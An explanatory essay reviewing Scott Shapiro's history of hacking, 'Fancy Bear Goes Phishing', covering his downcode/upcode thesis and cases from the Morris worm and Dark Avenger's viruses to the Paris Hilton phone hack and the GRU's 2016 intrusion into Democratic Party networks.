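# Scott J. Shapiro's "Fancy Bear Goes Phishing": its argument and its five hacks

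## The book's argument and the Morris worm of 1988

*Fancy Bear Goes Phishing* (2023) is a history of computer hacking by Scott J. Shapiro, a professor of law and philosophy at Yale who directs its cybersecurity lab. It spends two chapters on each of the five hacks in its subtitle: a self-copying program that overwhelmed the internet in 1988, the viruses of a Bulgarian programmer who called himself Dark Avenger, the theft of photographs from Paris Hilton's phone account, the Russian intrusion into the Democratic National Committee before the 2016 election, and the Mirai botnet, a large network of hijacked devices controlled by a few young men. The book ends with a conclusion on remedies and a short epilogue.

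Shapiro came to the subject from the law of war. He and a Yale colleague, Oona Hathaway, had written *The Internationalists*, a history of four centuries of war and efforts to stop it, and the obvious next question was how that history changes when states attack each other through computers. He had studied computer science at Columbia and run a small database company, but he closed it in the early 1990s and by his own account hardly thought about computing for almost three decades. To catch up, he relearned the C programming language, sat in on a graduate course on operating systems and hacked his own law school's website. *Fancy Bear Goes Phishing* examines why the internet is still so insecure, how hackers get in, and what companies, states and ordinary users can do about it.

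### Downcode, upcode and metacode

Shapiro's answer uses two terms of his own, *downcode* and *upcode*. Downcode is all computer code, from the instructions inside a microchip to operating systems and websites. Upcode is everything that guides the people who write code and use computers, including psychology, personal morality, social norms, company policy, markets and law. The names refer to a typist's hands on a keyboard, with downcode below the fingertips and upcode above them.

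Shapiro's central claim is that upcode shapes downcode, and his example is Windows 10, which has some 50 million lines of code. Programmers joined Microsoft because social norms make it a prestigious employer. Managers told them what to write, under company policy. Microsoft could pay them because the law gives it ownership of the code, which brings in revenue. They came to work each day because of private motives and social expectations, and they could carry out a large plan because human beings are good at planning. If the finished program has a vulnerability, a flaw that lets someone do what the owner did not permit, some of its causes will lie in this upcode. In a summary of the book for the Next Big Idea Club, Shapiro even says that cybersecurity is not an engineering problem.

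Shapiro's idea closely resembles an earlier one from the law professor Lawrence Lessig, whose *Code: And Other Laws of Cyberspace* (1999) described four forces that govern behavior: law, social norms, markets and code. In the blog post *Book Review* (2026), Jim Lippard, a former operating-system developer, regards Shapiro's scheme as a simplified version of Lessig's, with law, norms and markets merged into upcode, and finds it too simple. Law, norms and markets can indeed push behavior in different directions, and a single word for all three gives a reformer little help in choosing which to change. But upcode also covers the quirks of individual minds, which are not on Lessig's list and which matter a good deal in the book's later cases. Shubha Ghosh, a law professor who reviewed the book for Jotwell in 2023, doubts that the border between upcode and downcode is clear, since a legal reform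 aimed at software makers is a change in upcode whose real target is downcode.

The remaining term, *metacode*, covers the principles that govern all computation. Shapiro traces them to "On Computable Numbers", a 1936 paper by the British mathematician Alan Turing. One principle is that computation is a physical process, which takes time and energy and leaves physical traces. For instance, a phone shifts slightly with each tap, so its motion sensor can give away a passcode.

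Another principle is that the same strings of ones and zeros can represent both code and data, as Shapiro explained to the physicist Sean Carroll in *Scott Shapiro on the Technology and Philosophy of Hacking*, an episode of Carroll's podcast. Code is an instruction, such as "add two numbers", and data is what the instruction acts on, such as "2". Turing, building on the work of the logician Kurt Gödel, saw that this was possible because numbers can represent both. A machine designed this way takes on a new task by loading a new program, whereas the programmers of ENIAC, an electronic computer of the 1940s, had to change the hardware. The design also creates code-data ambiguity, meaning that nothing in a string of digits determines whether it is code or data, so a hacker can send code where the machine expects data. Shapiro holds that nobody can patch this, because hackers exploit the same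 property that makes general-purpose computers possible.

### How the worm spread

On the evening of November 2, 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year graduate student at Cornell, logged in to a computer at MIT and released a worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine without a user's help. Shapiro puts the release at about eight o'clock, which is the time Morris gave at his trial, according to the notes in the Spanish edition, *Fancy Bear se va de phishing*. *The Internet Worm Program* (1988), a report that the Purdue computer scientist Eugene Spafford wrote within weeks of the event, puts the start at around six.

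Accounts of Morris's motive differ. Shapiro calls it purely scientific, an attempt to see how many computers Morris could infect. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that heard his case, described the goal in *United States v. Morris* (1991) as demonstrating how inadequate network security was. The program is compatible with either account. Spafford found that it damaged no files and sent no information back from the machines it entered, and he judged it benign in intent. But Morris plainly expected people to object. Spafford also found that he had disguised all the text in the program, apparently to hinder analysis, and the court noted that he launched it from MIT to hide his connection with Cornell.

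The worm could run only on Sun 3 workstations and VAX computers with the Berkeley version of UNIX, an operating system then standard in universities. One of its four ways into a computer was the "trusted hosts" feature, which let users move between certain machines without retyping a password. A copy of the worm looked up the trusted partners of the machine it was on and moved to them.

The worm also guessed passwords. UNIX stored them in scrambled form in a file that anyone could read, so the worm could scramble its own guesses and compare the results without visibly trying to log in. It tried the account name, the name doubled and the name backwards, then the user's first and last names, then a built-in list of 432 words, and finally the dictionary stored on the machine. Spafford cites earlier experience that the simplest of these guesses could work for up to 30 percent of passwords where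 users were naive about security. People often used the same password on several machines, so guessing it on one tended to get the worm into others.

The worm also exploited sendmail, the program that routed electronic mail. Sendmail had a debugging option that let testers enter commands in place of a recipient's address, and many vendors and administrators left the option in. The worm sent mail with commands in that place, and the receiving machine ran them. Some people had known about this hole for years. Appcanary's *A tale of two worms, three vulnerabilities, and one National Security Agency* reprints a message from the time in which the engineer Paul Vixie admitted this and added that he had thought the internet "just a darned polite place." His message strongly supports Shapiro's thesis, because it shows that people relied on good manners instead of repairing the hole.

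The worm's fourth way in was to attack finger, a directory service that gave out information about a machine's users. This attack is the most instructive of the four and is explained separately below.

The crashes, which Morris did not intend, resulted from the way the worm handled duplicate copies. He wanted only one copy on each machine, because several would slow the computer and reveal the worm. Each new copy therefore checked for one already running, and normally one of the two would quit. But Morris worried that administrators would fake the signal to keep the worm out, so he added an exception. According to the court, the worm copied itself anyway every seventh time it found a copy already running. Spafford, who analyzed the code, describes the rule slightly differently, saying that one copy in seven skipped the check and never took part in removing duplicates.

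Either way, the rule slows the growth in the number of copies but doesn't cap it. A machine that the worm reached seventy times in a night would end up with about ten permanent copies. Each copy kept attacking other machines, so the arrivals multiplied too. If *N* permanent copies each reach an already infected machine *k* times an hour, they add roughly *kN*/7 permanent copies an hour, which is exponential growth. A ratio of one in seventy would have cut the growth rate to a tenth, but the growth would still have been exponential.

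Morris expected a few extra copies of the worm and counted on shutdowns, which a typical machine went through every week or two, to remove them. Spafford found other faults in the program. A copy that was due to quit did so only after it was well into guessing passwords, and a copy that could find no new target elsewhere would try to infect a machine on its own local network on every pass through its main loop.

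Shapiro follows the result hour by hour at the University of Utah. The first attack there came at 12:09 a.m. The load, which on an ordinary night ranged between 0.5 and 2, reached 5 within eleven minutes. It was 7 at 12:41 and 16 twenty minutes later, and five minutes after that the system went down. The administrator, Jeff Forys, killed the copies one by one, only for the load to climb to 27 within the hour. He switched the network off and on again, and it went to 37. (Shapiro explains "load" as the amount of data on the network. It is almost certainly the UNIX load average, a count of the programs competing for the processor, which also fits Spafford's description of machines choked with running processes.)

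The worm affected 80 of 100 computers at Carnegie Mellon and 200 of 300 at the University of Wisconsin, and it froze about a fifth of the machines in Cornell's computer science department. Spafford says it affected thousands of machines in all. At Morris's request, a friend at Harvard sent an anonymous warning with instructions for stopping the worm, but the worm had already clogged the network so badly that the message took two days to arrive. In his review of *Fancy Bear Goes Phishing*, Sven Dietrich (2025) points out that the episode led to the founding of the CERT Coordination Center, a clearinghouse for security emergencies.

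### Achilles, the Tortoise and the finger service

The finger service waited for a request from another computer, read one line of text and sent back an answer. It stored the incoming line in a 512-byte buffer, a fixed stretch of memory. It read the line with *gets*, a standard C routine that copies whatever arrives without checking whether it fits. The worm sent 536 bytes, which overflowed the buffer.

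The buffer sat in a region of memory called the stack. Further along the stack, the computer stored a return address, the location of its next instruction once the current routine ended. The surplus 24 bytes ran past the end of the buffer and replaced that address with one pointing back into the buffer, where the worm had placed a few machine instructions among a good deal of padding. When the routine ended, the computer went to the new address and executed those instructions, which opened a command line that the worm controlled remotely. On Sun machines the attack just crashed the service, because Morris had written the instructions only for the VAX.

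This is a clear example of code-data ambiguity. The finger service should have stored the 536 bytes and used them to look something up, but the machine ran part of them as code. The mail attack exploited the same ambiguity by putting commands where an address belonged.

Shapiro introduces the matter with a Lewis Carroll story, in a chapter called "How the Tortoise Hacked Achilles." Achilles tries to make the Tortoise accept the conclusion of a simple argument. The Tortoise grants both premises but declines to draw the conclusion. Achilles then asks it to grant that if the premises are true, the conclusion must be true. The Tortoise agrees, has Achilles write this in a notebook as a third premise, and still declines. A fourth premise doesn't help, and neither would any number of further ones. The usual moral is that a reasoner has to apply a rule of inference, and that adding the rule to the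 premises achieves nothing.

James Voorhees (2023), in his review of *Fancy Bear Goes Phishing*, writes that Shapiro uses the parable of Achilles and the Tortoise to show the difference between code and data. This suggests a parallel in which premises are data and the rule that takes a reasoner from premises to conclusion is code. The Tortoise wins by getting Achilles to write the rule down as another premise, which treats code as data. Morris exploited the reverse confusion by getting the finger service to run input as code when it should have treated it as data.

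How much the principle explains is debatable, and programmers began debating it that same month, November 1988. One participant in an online discussion thought that separate memory for code and data would probably not have helped, because the stack holds return addresses as well as data. Someone replied, under the heading *Insecure hardware*, that separation would have stopped this attack, though perhaps not every similar one. Spafford recommended replacing *gets* with a routine that checks length. The Berkeley group searched its system and found only two network services that used the unsafe call. The attack depended on a missing length check as well as on the ambiguity. Shapiro may well be right that nobody can remove the ambiguity from a general-purpose computer, but engineers can reduce the number of places where it does harm.

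### The trial

Congress had passed the first federal law on computer crime in 1984, after hearings at which members watched excerpts from *WarGames*, a film about a teenager who nearly starts a nuclear war by modem. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 was stricter, and no case under it had reached a jury before prosecutors charged Morris. The jury convicted him, and in 1990 the judge sentenced him to three years' probation instead of prison, along with 400 hours of community service, a $10,050 fine and the cost of his supervision. Dealing with the worm cost each site an estimated $200 to more than $53,000.

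On appeal, Morris argued that the government had to prove that he meant to cause harm as well as to gain access. The statute punished anyone who "intentionally accesses" certain computers without authorization and thereby causes a loss of $1,000 or more, and the dispute was over whether "intentionally" applied to the loss as well as the access. The Second Circuit noted that the 1984 law had stated the mental requirement for both the access and the damage, while the 1986 provision stated it only for the access. The court concluded that intentional access was enough. On this reading, an experiment that goes wrong is a crime if the experimenter had no right to enter the machines.

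Morris also argued that he had a right to enter and had at most exceeded his authority, since he held accounts at Cornell, Harvard and Berkeley, and anyone on the network could send mail or make a finger request. The judges answered that he had not used the mail and finger programs "in any way related to their intended function," and that the worm had also guessed passwords on machines where he had no account. The appeal to intended function bears on Shapiro's scheme because the finger service could not distinguish a proper request from an attack, and the court drew that distinction by looking outside the program, to what people had meant it to do.

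### UNIX, Multics and the ends of the network

Shapiro blames the worm's success largely on the origins of UNIX. Ken Thompson and Dennis Ritchie wrote it at Bell Labs for researchers who wanted to share a computer's resources, and it gave users more privileges than they needed because that made their work easier. Ritchie conceded in 1979 that UNIX had not been developed "with security, in any realistic sense, in mind." Shapiro attributes the system's many security holes to upcode, in this case the habits of a research community that valued convenience and collaboration.

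The prologue is the weaker part of the story. UNIX grew out of dissatisfaction with Multics, an earlier and more elaborate system that MIT, Bell Labs and General Electric designed with security in mind. Shapiro reports that the US Air Force tested Multics before buying it, found a way to break in within thirty minutes, and took another two hours to write the program. He then describes the Bell Labs group starting over, having learned from Multics' mistakes to keep things simple.

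Lippard, who worked on Multics from 1983 to 1989 and so has a stake in its reputation, objects to most of this. Bell Labs left the project in March 1969, and the Air Force assessment ran from July 1972 to October 1973, too late for the founders of UNIX to have learned from it. The thirty-minute figure assumed a computer science graduate with nine months' experience programming Multics and access to its source code. The Air Force bought several Multics systems anyway and ran them for decades. The developers corrected the flaws, and in 1985 Multics became the first operating system to earn the demanding B2 rating from the government's National Computer Security Center.

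Shapiro says that researchers left Multics because of its design, not its security, so the dates weaken his account of the split less than they weaken the impression that Multics was a dead end. The corrections don't undermine his larger thesis either. Lippard attributes the victory of UNIX partly to Honeywell, which came to sell Multics but put its money and marketing behind a different operating system, and partly to UNIX becoming open source in the early 1990s, while Multics did not until 2007. Those business decisions and licensing terms are what Shapiro calls upcode. The record of Multics suggests that engineers at the time knew enough to build a much safer shared computer if a customer wanted one.

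Shapiro also draws a lesson from the worm about where to look for weakness. By Lippard's account, he decides that his opening question was badly put. The internet follows the end-to-end principle, under which the network only transports data and leaves everything else to the computers at its edges, so the better question is why those computers are so insecure. Shortform's *Fancy Bear Goes Phishing Summary*, a commercial digest, reports that he compares blaming the internet to blaming the roads for a rise in bank robberies when the banks have poor locks. The worm fits this well, since all four of its ways in were features or flaws of individual machines, and computers that did not run the vulnerable kinds of UNIX were immune.

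Lippard thinks this move is too quick. Countries have built national firewalls, and organizations routinely filter traffic inside their networks. When an attacker floods a target with traffic, as the operators of the Mirai botnet did, the defense has to sit outside the victim's network, ideally spread over many locations, so that it can disperse and filter the flood before it arrives. Lippard also considers it an open question whether network providers should be liable for attacks that start with their customers. The night of the worm offers some evidence on both sides. Cornell's administrators, like many others, protected their machines by cutting them off from the network, a crude defense that acted on the connection instead of the computer. Spafford noted that these disconnections also slowed the delivery of the fixes.

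## Dark Avenger's viruses and the hack of Paris Hilton's phone

Unlike the Morris worm, which needed a network, the viruses in Shapiro's second case spread between personal computers mostly on floppy disks. An unusually large share of them came from Bulgaria. The Christian Science Monitor's *Bulgarian 'Dark Avenger' Part of East-Bloc Legacy* reports that 76 of the 318 viruses whose origin researchers knew in 1991 were Bulgarian.

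### The Bulgarian virus factory

The fullest explanation comes from Vesselin Bontchev, a researcher at the Bulgarian Academy of Sciences who became the country's leading opponent of viruses. Bontchev (1991) starts with a mistake in state planning. Bulgaria's communist leaders wanted a computer industry mainly to supply the Soviet Union and get around a Western embargo. State firms built illegal copies of Apple and IBM machines, and programmers learned to break the copy protection on Western software instead of writing their own. Schools taught computing to nearly everyone, so the country had many skilled young people with very little to do. It also had no copyright law for software, so a programmer could sell only two or three copies of a program before pirated ones took over. Programmers earned about a hundredth of an American's pay.

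Piracy also helped viruses spread, since people constantly passed copied disks around. The computers ran DOS, a Microsoft operating system with no security features, so any program could alter any other. The Guardian's *On the trail of the Dark Avenger* (2023), an extract from Shapiro's book, describes how Teodor Prevalsky wrote harmless viruses as experiments in artificial life. He shared his computer with four other researchers, and the viruses escaped and spread as far as the United States. The police could do nothing about people who released viruses deliberately, because no Bulgarian law forbade it. Around 1990 a student in Sofia opened a dial-up bulletin board, the Virus eXchange, where anyone who contributed a new virus could download the whole collection. It soon held about 300 viruses, so writing a new one was often easier than finding one it lacked.

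Dark Avenger, the best known of the Bulgarian virus writers, later disputed this explanation. He said that conditions were no more favorable in Bulgaria than elsewhere in Eastern Europe, and he blamed Bontchev's magazine articles for challenging virus writers and teaching them the craft. Shapiro agrees that the articles inspired new viruses. Bontchev, who had a reputation to protect, ranks easy access to information last among the causes he lists for Bulgaria. The two explanations are compatible, since idle talent and piracy help explain why Eastern Europe produced so many viruses (Bontchev puts the Soviet Union close behind Bulgaria), while the articles and the bulletin board may help explain why Bulgaria led.

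### How Eddie spread

Dark Avenger's first virus, Eddie, appeared in the spring of 1989. When a user started an infected program, the virus stayed in the computer's memory and let the program run as usual. Shapiro says it then infected each program the user loaded afterward. Bontchev found that merely copying or opening a file was enough to infect it. An antivirus program that could not detect Eddie therefore caused it to infect every program on the disk by opening each one to check it.

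On every sixteenth run of an infected program, Eddie overwrote a randomly chosen 512-byte sector of the disk with the beginning of its own code. This included the words "Eddie lives...somewhere in time!", a tribute to the heavy metal band Iron Maiden. The damage could go unnoticed for weeks, while the user kept backing up damaged files. Bontchev thought this did more harm than wiping the whole disk, since a user whose disk is wiped notices at once and can restore a clean backup.

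### Von Neumann's self-copying machine

Shapiro interrupts the Bulgarian story to explain how a program can copy itself. He turns to John von Neumann, the Hungarian-American mathematician who worked on the question in the late 1940s. A machine that builds a copy of itself seems to need a full description of itself. But if the description is part of the machine, it must include a description of the description, and so on without end.

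Von Neumann avoided the regress by using the description both as code to follow and as data to copy. Suppose machine *A* can build whatever a description specifies, machine *B* can copy any description without interpreting it, and machine *C* operates the other two. Call the three together *D*, and give *D* a description of *D* alone. *C* first has *A* follow the description, which produces a second *D*. *C* then has *B* copy the description and places the copy inside the new machine, which can now repeat the process. The description does not have to describe itself, because *B* copies it separately.

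A computer virus has less to do than von Neumann's machine, because the computer already supplies the equivalent of *A*, a device that carries out any instructions it receives. The virus only has to copy its own bytes into another program and arrange for them to run. One Bulgarian virus, Minimal-45, did this in 45 bytes.

### The mutation engine

Early antivirus scanners searched each file for a fixed string of bytes taken from a known virus, which worked because copies of a virus were alike. In early 1992 Dark Avenger released the Mutation Engine (MtE), a tool that defeated this method. It was a little over 2,000 bytes long, and a beginner could attach it to a virus without understanding how it worked.

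As a simplified example, suppose the body of a virus is the word COPYME. In one copy the engine moves each letter forward one place in the alphabet, which gives DPQZNF. In the next it moves them three places, which gives FRSBPH. A scanner looking for COPYME finds neither. But the scrambled text can't run, so each copy has to start with a readable instruction for unscrambling the rest, such as "move each letter back one." A scanner could search for that instruction if its wording never changed, so the engine varied it too. It might write "move each letter forward twenty-five," which has the same effect in a 26-letter alphabet, or insert steps that do nothing. No useful string then appears in every copy, although every copy does the same thing once it has unscrambled itself.

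Antivirus makers responded by looking for the engine's method instead of a fixed string. *MtE (Mutation Engine) Review*, an early analysis, came with a free program that used an algorithm to recognize the engine's output. In the toy example, this means checking whether a file opens with any wording the engine could produce. Another technique, which later became standard, is to run a suspect program inside a simulated computer until it unscrambles itself, and then search for the string COPYME.

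According to *1992 Michelangelo*, the better firms worked in two stages: they quickly shipped a detector that caught 90 to 99 percent of cases, and later one that caught them all. Complete detection mattered because a single missed copy could restart the infection. Ször and Ferrie (2001) recall in *Hunting for Metamorphic* that most products at first fell short of it, and that viruses of this kind put an end to some scanners. Penguin, Shapiro's British publisher, goes further and advertises that Dark Avenger "nearly destroyed the anti-virus industry." That seems exaggerated, since some researchers cracked the engine within months and a detector for it worked against every virus that used it.

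Penguin also credits Dark Avenger with the first mutating virus engine, which is true only in a narrow sense. Mark Washburn, an American programmer, had already written a virus that changed its unscrambling instructions from copy to copy. It appeared in 1990 under the name 1260, and Bontchev calls it the first entirely mutating virus. Dark Avenger packaged the technique so that others could use it.

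### What Dark Avenger told Sarah Gordon

The engine came with a demonstration virus dedicated to Sarah Gordon, an American with a background in juvenile corrections. She had started reading virus writers' forums after finding a virus on her secondhand computer, and had remarked there that she would like a virus named after her. Gordon had not yet spoken with Dark Avenger when the virus appeared, and when she later asked him about the dedication, he replied, "You said you wanted it." The published record supports less than Penguin's claim that he was in love and built the engine to impress her.

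Their exchanges offer a test of one of Shapiro's main claims, that hackers are normal people whose motives society can influence. In his own summary of the book, Shapiro describes cybercriminals as "by and large, rational people out to make a living." Dark Avenger did not mention money among the motives he described to Gordon in *Inside the mind of Dark Avenger*, an interview published in January 1993. He said he wrote his first virus because he was curious and nobody around him could tell him anything about viruses. He liked the idea that the American government could keep him out of the country but could not stop his virus. He resented well-connected people who left fast new computers idle while he struggled to get time on a slow one with no hard disk. He was happy to see Western antivirus programs list his work.

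These are ordinary feelings, and better jobs or easier access to computers might have relieved some of them. He was less clear about why he destroyed data. He told Gordon that destroying other people's data was wrong and that he was sorry, then said he didn't know why he had done it and hadn't cared. He also blamed his victims for using pirated software. Bontchev reports that Dark Avenger had earlier answered that "destroying data is a pleasure." He classes him as a "technopath" and considers the other Bulgarian virus writers merely childish or irresponsible.

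The interview is weak evidence either way. Gordon edited five months of messages into one text and let Dark Avenger remove whatever he wanted. The hacker magazine Phrack printed an accusation that the whole relationship was a scam, along with Gordon's rebuttal. Nobody has established who Dark Avenger was. Gordon thought he had very little in common with the virus writers she usually talked to, so he is a poor case to generalize from.

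Gordon's broader research supports Shapiro better. For her 1994 study, *The Generic Virus Writer*, she collected 64 responses from people involved in virus writing: 18 completed surveys, 43 conversations and 3 hostile replies. She examined four people closely, using the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's stages of moral development. One was a polite 16-year-old from a comfortable home who called destructive code unethical but had released about twenty viruses. She concluded that virus writers varied a great deal and that some were within the normal moral range for their age. The sample was self-selected, and she could not confirm that every respondent had written the viruses he claimed.

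Gordon reasoned that if such people were normal, most should grow out of writing viruses. *Throwback Thursday* (Gordon, 1999) reported that, of her four subjects, the college student had stopped and the former virus writer had not gone back. She had lost touch with the adult, and the teenager's outcome was still uncertain. Some of Bontchev's subjects also stopped, including one who found viruses too easy to be interesting and took up antivirus programs instead. But Gordon also saw older people joining in. The average age in one active group was 23 and the oldest member was 33, and people who are already adults are unlikely to stop because they grow up.

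### Why insecure software sold

After describing the people who attacked Microsoft's products, Shapiro explains in the chapter "Winner Take All" why those products were so easy to attack. According to Shortform's *1-Page Book Summary of Fancy Bear Goes Phishing*, he argues that one company tends to end up dominating the market for operating systems, so companies put winning the market ahead of protecting their customers.

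People choose an operating system for the programs that run on it, and programmers write for the system with the most users, so a small early lead grows. Customers who have bought programs and learned a system are then reluctant to switch. A company that spends an extra year on security gives its rivals a year to win those customers first. It also gets little credit, because buyers can see a new feature but can't easily tell a secure program from an insecure one. Shapiro cites "Why Information Security Is Hard" (2001), in which the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson made much the same case and argued that shipping early and fixing problems later is rational in such a market. Shapiro adds that the law does almost nothing to change this incentive.

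Shapiro's argument explains the 1990s better than DOS. He notes that early personal computers hardly needed security, since their owners could protect their data by locking the door. Microsoft's later decisions are harder to excuse, because it kept adding powerful features after its customers had begun connecting their computers to one another.

Two outbreaks exploited features of Microsoft's software. Melissa, released in March 1999, was a Word document containing a macro, a small program that could run when someone opened the file. The macro used Outlook, Microsoft's mail program, to send the document to the first fifty entries in the victim's address book. If only one recipient in ten had opened it on a suitable machine, each infection would have led to five more, and the eighth round alone would have infected about 390,000 computers. ILOVEYOU followed in May 2000 as an email attachment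 that looked like a text file, because Windows by default hid the part of the name that marked it as a program. It mailed itself to the victim's whole address book and overwrote files on the disk.

Neither needed a programming error like the missing length check that Morris exploited. Word, Outlook and Windows worked as Microsoft had designed them, and the design let a document or a message act as a program. Dietrich (2025), in *Cipher Book Review, Issue E184*, also points to the growing number of internet users who were unaware of the dangers. (Shapiro calls such hybrids of virus and worm "vorms," a coinage that Lippard considers unnecessary.)

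The law still had gaps. Melissa's author, David L. Smith, went to prison in the United States, but prosecutors in the Philippines dropped the case against Onel de Guzman, the student behind ILOVEYOU, because no Philippine law covered what he had done. Enforcement had some effect on other virus writers. Gordon found that many wiped their hard drives after Melissa and resolved to lie low.

In January 2002 Bill Gates announced a program called Trustworthy Computing and told Microsoft's staff to put fixing security ahead of adding features when they had to choose. The company halted work on Windows for about two months while programmers took security training and searched existing code for flaws. It later made security reviews a required part of development, and in 2004 it released an update to Windows XP that turned on the firewall by default. But progress was uneven. The Blaster worm spread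 through a Windows flaw in 2003, and Microsoft didn't begin blocking macros by default in Office files from the internet until 2022.

Microsoft's change in policy led to safer programs, which is good evidence for Shapiro's thesis that upcode shapes downcode. It is less clear whether such a change requires new law. Microsoft acted without a new law, after the worms of 2001 had angered large customers. But it had already won its market by then and could risk slowing down, while a company still fighting for its position might not.

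### The Hilton hack

In February 2005, private photographs, notes and celebrity phone numbers from Paris Hilton's phone, a T-Mobile Sidekick, appeared online. The Sidekick had a camera and a keyboard. Pollstar's *Gigs & Bytes* recounts a T-Mobile commercial for it in which the rapper Snoop Dogg texts for advice about fabric softener, and Shapiro named his chapter "Snoop Dogg Does His Laundry" after it. The phone stored its owner's data on T-Mobile's servers, which was one of its selling points. A thief with access to Hilton's account could therefore take her data without touching her phone.

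Early explanations of the hack were guesses. Techdirt's *How Paris Hilton Got Hacked?* (2005) repeated the theory that someone had answered her password-reset question, which asked for her favorite pet's name; her dog Tinkerbell was famous. An earlier breach was also possible. InfoSec News' *How Paris Got Hacked?* described a chat log from March 2004, apparently involving a hacker named Jacobsen, that already contained Hilton's T-Mobile password.

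The best account came in May from the Washington Post reporter Brian Krebs, who had interviewed one of the hackers online. *Paris Hilton Hack Started With Old-Fashioned Con* (Krebs, 2005) traced the break-in to a deceptive phone call. The group had found a flaw in the handling of Sidekick passwords that let them take over an account if they had the customer's phone number. One of them called a T-Mobile store in California, posed as a manager, and got the address of an internal customer-records site and the store's username and password. They looked up Hilton's number there and reset her password, which gave them access to everything she had stored. Most of this rests on the hacker's word. He supplied an image of the internal site, but Krebs reported that T-Mobile declined to comment on it and that its authenticity was unconfirmed.

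The same chapter explains SQL injection, a different kind of attack that plays no part in Krebs's account. SQL is a language for giving instructions to databases. A carelessly written website inserts whatever a visitor types into an instruction such as "find the customer named ___." A visitor who enters "Smith, or any customer at all" changes the instruction, and the database may return every record. This is another case of code-data ambiguity. Programmers can prevent the attack by sending the visitor's text separately from the instruction, so that the database treats it only as data. That would not have protected Hilton, because the store employee trusted a caller without checking who he was, and the reset system let someone other than the customer change a password.

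Company policy helps explain the employee's mistake. Security writer Bruce Schneier's *Paris Hilton Cellphone Hack* quotes a source of Krebs's who said that companies put poorly paid staff on the phones with minimal training, most of it about call times, scripts and sales. The people harmed had no say in these practices. Hilton lost her privacy, and MTV's *Paris Hilton's Private Stuff All Over The Internet* reported that Christina Aguilera, Eminem and others in her address book had to change their numbers.

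Shapiro identifies the hacker as Cameron LaCroix, who was a 16-year-old in Massachusetts at the time and, according to Prospect, wanted to be famous. In September 2005, *Teen Pleads Guilty to Hacking Paris Hilton's Phone* (Krebs, 2005) reported that the boy had been sentenced to 11 months in a juvenile facility, followed by two years of supervised release, for a string of crimes. The boy had also admitted to Krebs that he was a leading figure in a break-in at the data company LexisNexis, which exposed more than 300,000 personal records. LaCroix did not grow out of hacking the way Gordon's younger subjects were expected to. In 2014 a federal court sentenced him to four years in prison for new offenses, including breaking into police computers, stealing payment card data and changing grades at a community college.

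## The Democratic National Committee intrusion and the Mirai botnet

Officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, began their 2016 operation against the Democratic Party by posing as Google to get people's email passwords. The Hilton hack also began with impersonation. Tricking people into giving up passwords or access by posing as someone they trust is called phishing. The American security firm CrowdStrike calls this group of officers Fancy Bear, the source of Shapiro's title.

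### The false warnings

The most detailed public account is *United States of America v. Viktor Borisovich Netyksho* (2018), a District of Columbia grand jury's indictment of twelve GRU officers. Its allegations are very specific, though they are not findings. On March 19, 2016, Senior Lieutenant Aleksey Lukashev and his colleagues emailed John Podesta, the chairman of Hillary Clinton's campaign. The message looked like a Google security notice and told him to change his password. Its link led to a page the GRU had built, and a link-shortening service hid the page's real address.

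Podesta had the message checked. Prospect's *The age of the hack* (2023) reports that his security adviser, Charles Delavan, called it "legitimate" and later said he had meant to type "illegitimate." By March 21 the officers had stolen more than 50,000 emails from the account.

The hackers targeted over 300 people connected with the campaign and the party, so the trick didn't have to work often. If each person had a 2 percent chance of falling for it, independently of the others, the chance that all 300 would resist would be 0.98^300, or about 0.2 percent.

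### Why the warning worked

Billy Rinehart, a Democratic staff member, opened his version of the message at four in the morning on March 22 in a Honolulu hotel room. According to Prospect, the message said that someone had his password. It gave the time of the break-in, the intruder's network address and a location in Ukraine, and it urged him to change the password immediately. Rinehart clicked the link, typed his password into the fake page and went to work. Shapiro calls this a "mudge," short for malicious nudge.

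Shapiro explains Rinehart's mistake with the work of the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky on mental shortcuts. One shortcut is representativeness, in which people judge whether something belongs to a category by how closely it resembles a typical member. The email looked like a Google warning, so Rinehart took it for one. But resemblance is useful evidence only if fakes look different. If someone receives one real warning and three perfect imitations in a year, each has a 25 percent chance of being real, however convincing it looks.

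Another shortcut is availability, which means judging how likely an event is by how easily examples come to mind. Stories about Eastern European hackers were familiar, so a break-in from Ukraine was easy to believe, and the exact time and address made it easy to picture.

The email also exploited loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size. It made doing nothing look like a way to lose the account. (Prospect describes loss aversion as an unwillingness to spend time and effort. That is a different reason for clicking, though probably also a real one, since the safe course was to open a new browser window and change the password there.)

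Shapiro connects these habits to the metacode principle that computation is a physical process. The brain is a computing device too, so people have to save time and energy when they think. He concludes that phishing is a matter of cognitive science, not computer science.

This explains why people need shortcuts, but not why they have these particular ones. It is a poor explanation of loss aversion, which concerns what people value and doesn't obviously save any calculation. Technology may still help. The Clinton campaign did not require multi-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone. Secureworks' *IRON TWILIGHT Supports 'Active Measures'*, a security firm's analysis of Fancy Bear, recommends it as a defense against the group's attacks on email. With that protection, a password alone would not have opened Podesta's account. But the campaign's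 failure to require it was a policy decision, which is upcode in Shapiro's sense.

### Inside the party's networks

On April 6 an employee of the Democratic Congressional Campaign Committee (DCCC), which supports the party's candidates for the House of Representatives, entered her password on another fake page. Six days later the officers used it to enter the DCCC's network. They installed a program called X-Agent on at least ten computers to record keystrokes and take screenshots. On April 18 it captured the login of an employee who also had access to the Democratic National Committee (DNC), and the officers used that login to enter the DNC's network. By June they had gained access to about 33 DNC computers. Between May 25 and June 1 they stole thousands of emails from the DNC's mail server.

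CrowdStrike, which the party hired that spring, found both Fancy Bear and a second group, Cozy Bear, in the DNC's network. Cozy Bear had been there since the summer of 2015. The firm saw no sign that the two groups were cooperating or knew about each other. The US government later attributed Cozy Bear to the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service. Nobody has shown that Cozy Bear published anything it took from the DNC.

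CrowdStrike began removing the intruders in June, but one copy of X-Agent survived until October. On June 14 the DNC announced that Russians had hacked it, and the GRU officers responded by inventing Guccifer 2.0, supposedly a lone Romanian hacker. According to the Grand Jury for the District of Columbia, they gave themselves away on the afternoon of June 15, when someone logged in to a GRU server in Moscow and searched for English phrases such as "worldwide known" and "think twice about." Guccifer 2.0's first post, which used both, appeared about two hours later.

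Bitcoin payments also connected Guccifer 2.0 to DCLeaks, a site that had been publishing stolen emails since June 8. The same pool of bitcoin paid for the DCLeaks server and for an account that the officers used to log in to Guccifer 2.0's Twitter page. Before the indictment, Secureworks had linked Fancy Bear to the GRU mainly through its choice of targets and conceded that it had no direct evidence, so these details strengthened the case considerably.

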